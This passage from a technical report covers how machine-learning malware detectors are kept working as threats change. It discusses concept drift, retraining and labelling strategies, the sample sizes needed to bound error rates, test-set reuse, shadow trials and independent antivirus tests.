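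They compared the two on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They used the first three months of apps to choose 20,000 of Drebin's features. Every month, they retrained two versions of a neural network on the latest three months of apps. One version kept the original features throughout, and the other used a new set chosen each month. A third network was never retrained.

The network without retraining declined, while the two retrained networks held up about equally well. The one that kept the original features was slightly ahead in later years. Over the same period, the number of distinct features in the apps grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. Only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred at the end, but these were apparently enough for the retrained network to keep up. The result was similar with less training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with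 two other types of model.

They found the same on Windows files from EMBER. F1 dropped by 17% in early 2018 without retraining, but with retraining the original features still gave an F1 of 0.93 at the end of the year. *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Zhang, 2024) also found data-space drift in logs from a working security centre.

These experiments make outdated features an unlikely explanation for the decline. They don't distinguish between the other causes, because data-space drift includes both new attacks and changes in how features relate to labels.

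*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites contrary evidence from a study in which updating the features as well as the classifier improved F1 by 22.05% on one Android dataset and 8.77% on another, compared with updating the classifier alone. The benefit probably depends on how well the original features cover lasting behaviour.

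### Comparing a detector before and after an update

Developers usually decide whether to deploy an updated detector by checking its score. Fan, Shibahara and colleagues, in *Understanding Update of Machine-Learning-Based Malware Detection by Clustering Changes in Feature Attributions*, looked instead at which features had gained or lost influence. They calculated SHAP values for the same app before and after the update. If a feature's value rises from v₁ to v₂, its rate of increase is

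(v₂ − v₁ + 0.01) / (the smaller of |v₁| and |v₂| + 0.01)

A rise from 0.001 to 0.10 gives a rate of about 10, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 gives a rate of 1. The rate is therefore highest for features that the detector has just started to use. For a fall, the 0.01 in the numerator is subtracted, and the rate is negative. The method then groups apps in which roughly the same features changed sharply, and reports the groups whose verdicts changed.

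To create bad updates deliberately, they gave a random forest unrepresentative new malware. The table shows the second of their three updates. The last column counts malicious apps whose verdict the update corrected, minus those it spoiled, out of about 220:

| Malware added in the update | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on later apps | Net verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old detector) | 0.972 | 0.893 | – |
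| Sample from all six months | 0.952 | 0.927 | 70 |
| Latest month only | 0.954 | 0.951 | 104 |
| Three large families only | 0.969 | 0.898 | −17 |
| Easily detected malware only | 0.973 | 0.873 | 0 |

Cross-validation favoured the worst update because the malware it was tested on was easy to detect. The net number of corrected verdicts separated the two useful updates from the others without any later data. In the update with three families, the method also found a group of malicious apps that the old detector had caught and the new one missed. Features naming the code packages com.qihoo.util and blue.sky.vn had lost their influence on the verdicts for these apps.

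Fan and colleagues treat a small number of groups as a sign of overfitting, since it suggests that the detector learned about only a few kinds of malware from the update. This sign was less reliable, because the sample from all six months produced only one group in the second update but clearly improved the detector. In the other two updates, both versions with poorly chosen malware had a higher AUC on later apps than the old detector, so it is also debatable whether they were failures.

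Kalný and colleagues compared decision rules across time. For each two-month period, they trained a small decision tree with ten features on the six largest malware families among EMBER2024's Windows files. They converted each tree into rules and added up how much the rules used each feature, counting each condition as a fraction of its rule (a quarter in a rule with four conditions). They then tested whether changes in these totals between periods were related to the next change in accuracy.

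For trees that separated one malware family from another, the best comparison had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy, with values from 0.09 to 0.81. On the same task, the share of verdicts withheld by Barbero and colleagues' conformal method had an average correlation of 0.23, but it did better for some pairs of families.

The results were weaker for trees that separated malware from harmless files, as a detector must. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another, so no single alarm rule would suit both. The collection covers 64 weeks, or only a handful of two-month periods, and correlations over so few points are very uncertain. Comparing rules can show an analyst what changed, but the evidence that it predicts failures is weak.

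### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Operators can retrain at fixed intervals or only when a monitor detects a change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* compared the two on five families of Android malware. It split each family into chronological batches of 50 apps and trained models to distinguish it from another family.

One of its monitors is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the apps in a batch. If the ratio of apps outside to apps inside changes by more than a set amount in a later batch, the system retrains the model. Another monitor looks for changes in how the apps cluster, and a third uses a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy. These are the results for a neural network:

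| When the model is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | 0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 94.9% | about 65% |
| Clustering | 94.8% | about 58% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | about 69% |

The best monitor kept 87% of the gain from constant retraining with about a third of the work. The study didn't test retraining after every third batch, which would save about as much work, so its results can't show that detecting drift is better than retraining less often.

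The absolute scores are also optimistic. The study tuned its models on the test data and gave each retrained model correctly labelled apps from the batch it was about to classify. It included no harmless apps, so it measured how well models distinguish malware families rather than how well they detect malware.

In *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines*, Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin tried to build a drift alarm that also identifies the cause. They added two classifiers that learn which malware and harmless apps the main detector already covers. If the main detector makes more errors but these classifiers still recognise the apps, the detector's boundary was probably misplaced from the start. If they no longer recognise the apps, the malware or the harmless apps have changed.

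In one test, the early errors suggested a misplaced boundary. The researchers thought this happened because they had discarded most of the harmless apps to balance the data, and the method reported the problem less often when they kept more of them. A changed class could still mean either a new attack or a changed relation, so the method separates only some of the causes.

Retraining as soon as a class changed gave better average F1 over time than waiting for the main detector's errors to rise. According to the abstract, this also requires fewer retrainings, but the timed examples needed more: 13 instead of 5 on one dataset and 19 instead of 5 on the other. Total running time was about nine times as long. The alarms also depend on getting correct labels soon after the apps arrive.

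Not every study finds that retraining helps much. Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2025) report in *Exposing the Limitations of Machine Learning for Malware Detection Under Concept Drift* that retraining only marginally improved malware detection and made results on harmless samples worse. An operator who tracks only the detection rate after an update would miss the worse results on harmless samples.

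### Choosing what to label

Labels are often scarcer than computing time. For their monthly updates, Chen and colleagues assumed correct labels for every app in their collection, about 3,700 a month. A company that can label 80 samples a day could label 2,400 a month. *CITADEL* (2025) puts the number of new Android malware samples at nearly 300,000 a month, so that company could label at most about 0.8% of them.

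Active learning usually has analysts label the samples a detector is least certain about, so they never see the attacks it confidently mistakes for harmless inputs. In AURORA, F1 fell for every detector despite 400 new labels a month. *CITADEL* selects samples by confidence, distance from known samples and closeness to the decision boundary. It also learns from unlabelled apps by randomly changing or hiding some of their features during training.

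### Forgetting old attacks

Retraining only on recent data can make a detector miss attacks it used to catch, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An attacker could then reuse old malware. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into each update. *MalCL* (2025) distinguishes exact replay, which stores real samples, from generative replay, which uses a second model to produce imitations. Generative replay is useful when developers can no longer access the old data.

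*MADAR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found methods developed for images worked poorly against forgetting in malware classifiers, and that replay worked better than the alternatives. The choice of stored samples matters. EMBER2024's thousands of tiny families supply less than 1% of its malware, so 10,000 malicious files stored at random would include fewer than 100 from all of those families combined.

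Replay is also less useful when the relation between features and labels has changed, because the detector learns an outdated rule from the old examples. Even without such a change, adding new examples can make a detector worse at catching threats it already detected. For example, adding one family of jailbreaks to MTK's stored prompts lowered its detection of the others. Ordinary updates can also weaken a detector's resistance to adaptive attackers.

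### Learning from its own mistakes

Some systems avoid manual labelling by training on their own verdicts, called pseudo-labels. Suppose 1,000 files from a new malware family arrive and the detector catches 600. The other 400 enter the training data labelled harmless. If those 400 make up one whole variant, every example of that variant has the wrong label, and the next update increases the detector's confidence in the wrong verdict.

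Chen and colleagues measured the harm from self-labeling in DroidEvolver, the self-updating Android detector that Barbero and colleagues had also tested. They used Drebin's features and apps from 2015 and 2016. F1 was about 0.6 to 0.7 when DroidEvolver trained on its own labels and above 0.8 when it trained on correct ones. The harm began in the first test month. Adding new features made almost no difference with correct labels but helped when the labels were wrong, so Chen and colleagues' finding about fixed features may not hold for systems that label their own data.

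Better ways of choosing pseudo-labels can postpone the need for analysts. Alam and colleagues developed ADAPT to do this, but they acknowledge that real labels may eventually be needed, so they also tested a version in which analysts label the 50 apps with the most uncertain predictions each month.

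## What should be tested before a detector is deployed?

Suppose a company has built a detector for malicious email attachments. It will release the detector only if it catches at least 90% of attacks and flags at most 0.1% of harmless files. The developers set the threshold on validation data and then leave it alone. They test the detector on three sets of 2,000 malicious and 2,000 harmless files, and also look at each attack family in the later files:

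| Test | Attacks caught | Harmless files flagged | Likely fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 98.5% | 0.1% | None visible | Continue testing |
| Files from the next three months | 91% | 0.2% | Some loss on newer attacks | Find the cause and plan retraining |
| Files from another company's mail | 70% | 1.6% | Hidden overfitting | Postpone the release and look for a shortcut |
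| Malicious disk images among the later files | 30% | – | Hidden underfitting | Improve the features or use a separate detector |

If the company had tested only on the random split, it would have released this detector. It doesn't, because the detector's score falls to 70% on another company's mail. To look for a shortcut, the developers change one property of a file at a time. They find that many verdicts depend on the field that names the program used to create the file. Nearly all the training malware came from one collector, whose software had overwritten that field.

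Disk images (files that imitate a drive) make up only 40 of the 2,000 later attacks, so missing 28 of them lowers the average by just 1.4 points. The detector also misses most of the 400 such attacks in its training data, so more examples alone are unlikely to help.

None of these tests includes attackers who respond to the detector. To test against such attackers, the developers need at least one attack method that they kept out of training entirely.

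### How many samples does a low error rate require?

The detector flagged two harmless files in the random-split test and four in the later one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with a true false-positive rate of 0.3%, a test of 2,000 files would produce two or fewer false alarms about 6% of the time, so the company hasn't yet shown that its detector meets the 0.1% limit on any data.

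If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among n independent harmless files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. Showing that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent harmless files with no false alarms. The company with a million events a day, which needed a rate of about 0.01%, would have to test 30,000.

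The same rule applies to missed attacks. If a detector catches all 50 attacks of one family, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%. Small samples are much better for finding a serious weakness than for ruling out a modest one. For example, if a detector catches 12 of 40 disk images, its true detection rate is probably below 50%.

Estimating an error rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, give the number of errors a test must contain for the true rate to lie within a given distance of the measured one, with 90% confidence. The last column applies their figures to an error rate of 0.1%:

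| Precision wanted | Errors needed | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50% of the measured rate | 11 | 11,000 |
| Within 30% | 30 | 30,000 |
| Within 10% | 260 | 260,000 |

All these numbers assume independent samples. Mansfield and Wayman, who tested devices such as fingerprint readers, warn that ten samples from each of 100 people are worth less than one from each of 1,000. In security, the equivalent of a person is a software maker, network or attack campaign. Campos held out whole campaigns for this reason.

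A standard formula estimates the loss. If n samples come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent samples. Suppose the 3,000 harmless files are 30 files from each of 100 software makers, and ρ is 0.2. They are then worth about 440 independent files, and a test without false alarms shows only that the rate is below roughly 0.7%.

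Related samples can still be worth collecting if they take little extra effort. In one of Mansfield and Wayman's examples, testers can use the same effort to test either 240 people once or 200 people six times each. By the formula, the 1,200 related results provide more information than the 240 single results unless ρ exceeds 0.8. Mansfield and Wayman advise testers to find as many different people as they can and then take several samples from each. Beyond some size, a biased choice of samples causes more error than chance does, and a larger test of the same kind won't help.

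### Overfitting to a reused test set

The developers remove the misleading field and retrain. On the other company's mail, the new version catches 88% of attacks and flags 0.3% of harmless files. But they have now used that mail to choose a version, so it no longer counts as an unseen source. If they keep adjusting the detector until it passes, they may only be fitting it to those 4,000 files.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01, the size that chance typically produces. A simple classifier that combined the 500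 of these features with the strongest training correlations was over 63% accurate on the held-out set.

By chance, each of the 500 features correlated slightly with the held-out labels, by about 0.015 on average. These correlations add up to about 7.6 in favour of the correct label, and the sum has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4. The advantage is therefore 0.34 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 63%. Using the test set to choose thousands of parts of a single detector inflates its score far more than choosing the best of 20 finished detectors, which added a point or two in the earlier example.

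Their remedy, a program called Thresholdout, stands between the developers and the held-out set:

1. The developers submit a detector, and the program measures its accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a margin, the program returns the training accuracy. The developers learn only that the detector has not overfitted noticeably.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise and deducts one from a budget.
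4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The program also varies the margin slightly at random. With a margin of 0.04, it prevented the overfitting in the experiment, although the settings were looser than the proof requires. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the features a real connection to the label, the method still found a good classifier. The guarantee covers only new data from the same distribution, so it does not apply when threats change.

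Most companies can use simpler remedies. Arp and colleagues recommend setting the test data aside early and keeping them separate until the final evaluation. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, does something similar. Competitors see their scores on a public test set, while a second set stays hidden until the end (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that comparing scores on the two sets frequently reveals significant overfitting to the public one.

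Choices based on small score gains are most at risk of failing to hold on hidden data. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports that in one competition entry on muscle ultrasound images, large gains on the public set carried over to the hidden one, but gains smaller than about 0.01 tended not to. The 0.01 threshold applies to that entry, which was scored on 103 images. Developers can set their own by estimating how much a score varies by chance and ignoring smaller gains.

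Developers can overfit a detector to a hidden test set if they repeatedly see its scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. Developers learn less about the hidden set if each test returns only "pass" or "fail". Suppose an inadequate detector has a 1% chance of passing by luck, and the developers stop at the first pass. Before each new attempt, they know only that all earlier ones failed, so the chance that any of ten inadequate versions passes is at most 10%.

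Reusing a test set does not always do much damage. Recht and colleagues found little sign of damage in two heavily used image tests, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests this is because similar models give developers less new information to overfit to. In security, new files also arrive every month, and testing on them is better than perfectly guarding an old test set because it protects against both reuse and ageing.

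### Running beside the existing system

Before relying on a detector, a company can run it on live inputs and record its verdicts without acting on them. This shows how many alarms the detector raises on the company's own traffic, where thresholds set on other data often fail, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with real users' prompts.

Suppose a customer runs the retrained attachment detector beside its existing one for a month. Both receive copies of the same 200,000 attachments, and analysts check the 700 files on which the two disagree:

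| | Flagged by both | New detector only | Existing detector only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachments | 350 | 550 | 150 | 198,950 |
| Attacks | Not checked | 60 | 40 | Unknown |
| Harmless files | Not checked | 490 | 110 | Unknown |

The new detector caught 20 more attacks than the existing one and raised 380 more false alarms. The customer can calculate these differences by labelling only the files on which the two detectors disagree, because they are either both right or both wrong about every other file.

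The detection rate is still unknown because nobody has checked the files that both detectors passed. If analysts examine a random 300 of these and find no attacks, up to 1% of all the files that both passed could still be malicious. That would be almost 2,000 missed attacks, far more than the 100 found among the files on which the detectors disagreed. Adding known attacks to the trial would help, but only for attacks the testers already have.

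Trials work best where people already check the system's output. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) describes how the FBI compared its fingerprint system's scores with examiners' decisions in routine work. Examiners had confirmed every candidate above a certain score, so the FBI let the system declare about 25% of matches automatically. This was good evidence about false matches at high scores, but it could not show how many true matches the system had failed to propose.

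The new and existing detectors must also receive the same inputs. If the existing one removes attacks first, the new one will seem to find very few. A trial in which the new detector blocks nothing also can't show how attackers will respond, because it gives them no reason to change.

### What can a buyer test?

A developer can retrain the detector, but a buyer usually has only the finished product. The buyer does have data that the developer has never seen:

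| Question | Developer | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work on later attacks? | Train on old files and test on newer ones | Block updates and test on newer files |
| Does it work on another source? | Leave whole datasets out of training | Test on the company's own files |
| Does it miss some families? | Break down training and test errors by family | Test on attacks that matter to the company |
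| Does it rely on a shortcut? | Change inputs, or remove a feature and retrain | Change inputs and compare verdicts |
| Does it suit live traffic? | Find customers willing to run a trial | Run a trial before buying |

A buyer can also ask where the training data came from, how the developer set the threshold, and how often the developer looked at the final test set. The buyer still needs to test the detector if the answers are good, and can start with any areas where answers are missing.

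Buyers should keep their test files private. If a product sends unknown files to its maker, the maker can add detection for them, so a single run can spoil the test set for later use. AV-Comparatives, an antivirus testing laboratory, sent makers the files their products had missed. Its *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples* reports that a hundred days later, many makers had added detection for every one. Their products would have scored 100% on the old test, but that score would be weak evidence of how well they detect new malware.

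### How independent antivirus tests work

Buyers without malware of their own can turn to published tests. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 Windows products on 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. The laboratory chose recent, common malware and grouped similar variants so that no malicious program would be over-represented. It also left out some of the oldest files that every product had detected.

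The laboratory scanned each file with and without an internet connection and then ran any file that the product had not detected. A product failed if it neither prevented nor reversed the malware's changes to the computer. These are the results for four of the products:

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Protected after running | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
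| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

The protection rate describes a whole product rather than its file detector alone. Panda's product detected little more than half the files offline but stopped over 99% of the malware once its online and behavioural checks could act. F-Secure's product missed two files and Kaspersky's missed three, which is not a meaningful difference, and the laboratory put both in its top group for protection. F-Secure's product still received a lower award because of its false alarms. The report does not give the number of clean files, so readers can't convert the false alarms into a rate.

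Eight of the 20 products use another maker's detection engine, so a buyer who installs two of them may gain less protection from the second than expected.

The test provides little evidence of how well products detect new threats. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting malware at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with their latest updates, so the makers had weeks to add detection for it. Another AV-Comparatives test, the *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), has 200 cases, so a product that stopped all of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 1.5%.

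### Tests that freeze the product

A retrospective test blocks a product's updates and tries it on malware that appeared later. It is the closest a product test comes to the time-ordered tests that researchers use. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the laboratory froze 12 products on 3 March 2015, disconnected them from their makers' online services and used 1,463 samples that first appeared shortly afterwards. It ran any sample that a product did not recognise. These are five of the results:

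| Product | Blocked | Left to the user | Missed | Protection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 1,448 | 0 | 15 | 99% | 9 |
| ESET | 1,253 | 0 | 210 | 86% | 1 |
| Emsisoft | 777 | 667 | 19 | 76% | 16 |
| Avast | 985 | 0 | 478 | 67% | 77 |
| ThreatTrack | 682 | 0 | 781 | 47% | 50 |

Protection ranged from 47% to 99%, compared with 99.09% to 99.98% in March 2026. The years, products and malware differ, but a frozen test clearly can separate products that would look alike with updates. (Emsisoft's rate depends on a scoring rule that gives half credit when the product asks the user what to do. It would be 99% if users always chose correctly and 53% if they never did.)

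Makers objected that the test excluded their online services. AV-Comparatives called this a "marketing excuse" because these services mostly recognise known malware, and some products took weeks to detect every sample even when connected. But AV-Comparatives (2012) had told readers of an earlier test not to worry about low percentages if they kept their products updated. A frozen test measures how well a detector handles malware its makers haven't seen, while an updated test better reflects the protection most customers get.

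Public tests of this kind have become rare. The list in AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* ends in 2015. The test took months of work, and the laboratory ran it only if enough product makers volunteered. Virus Bulletin began its own version in 2009. In *VB RAP testing*, Hawes (2009) presented it as a way to see how well products kept up with new malware. Virus Bulletin has since ended that test, explaining in *VB100 methodology* that its relevance had gradually decreased. The replacement test measures detection on a wide range of threats.

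Ordinary product tests continue. Virus Bulletin (2025) planned further rounds of its VB100 certification for 2026, and SE Labs (2026) published August results for both targeted attacks and common threats. A buyer who wants a retrospective result will probably have to keep a copy of the product, without updates, on an isolated machine.

### Do strict tests reject useful detectors?

Virus Bulletin's *11 out of 26 anti-virus products fail VB100 certification* (2009) reports that two complex viruses contributed to all 11 failures. At the time, a product had to detect every sample in the certification set and raise no false alarms. Virus Bulletin later allowed products to miss up to 0.5% of the malware and raise false alarms on up to 0.01% of clean files.

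The old rule was especially strict about false alarms because the clean set held 480,000 files. A product that wrongly flags one file in 100,000, with each error independent of the others, would average 4.8 false alarms on that set and have less than a 1% chance of raising none. Under the new rule, with about 100,000 clean files and roughly ten false alarms allowed, the same product would almost certainly pass.

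A test that is too small can also reject good detectors. Suppose the attachment detector's true false-positive rate were 0.05%, half the company's limit. If the test used 3,000 harmless files and allowed no false alarms, the detector would pass only 22% of the time. With 30,000 files, the company could allow up to 20 false alarms, and the detector would pass 92% of the time. In both tests, a detector right at the limit would have at most about a 5% chance of passing.

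Analysts who label 80 files a day would need about 38 working days to label a 3,000-file test and 375 to label a 30,000-file test. Developers can save time by using software already known to be clean, but those files may be easier to classify than a customer's own.

A detector that fails a review may still be useful in another role. The attachment detector flags too many harmless files to block mail automatically. But if it had run as a second detector and sent its alarms to analysts, in one month it would have caught 60 attacks that the customer's existing system missed, while adding about 18 files per day for the analysts to check. That may well be worthwhile for a customer with enough analysts.
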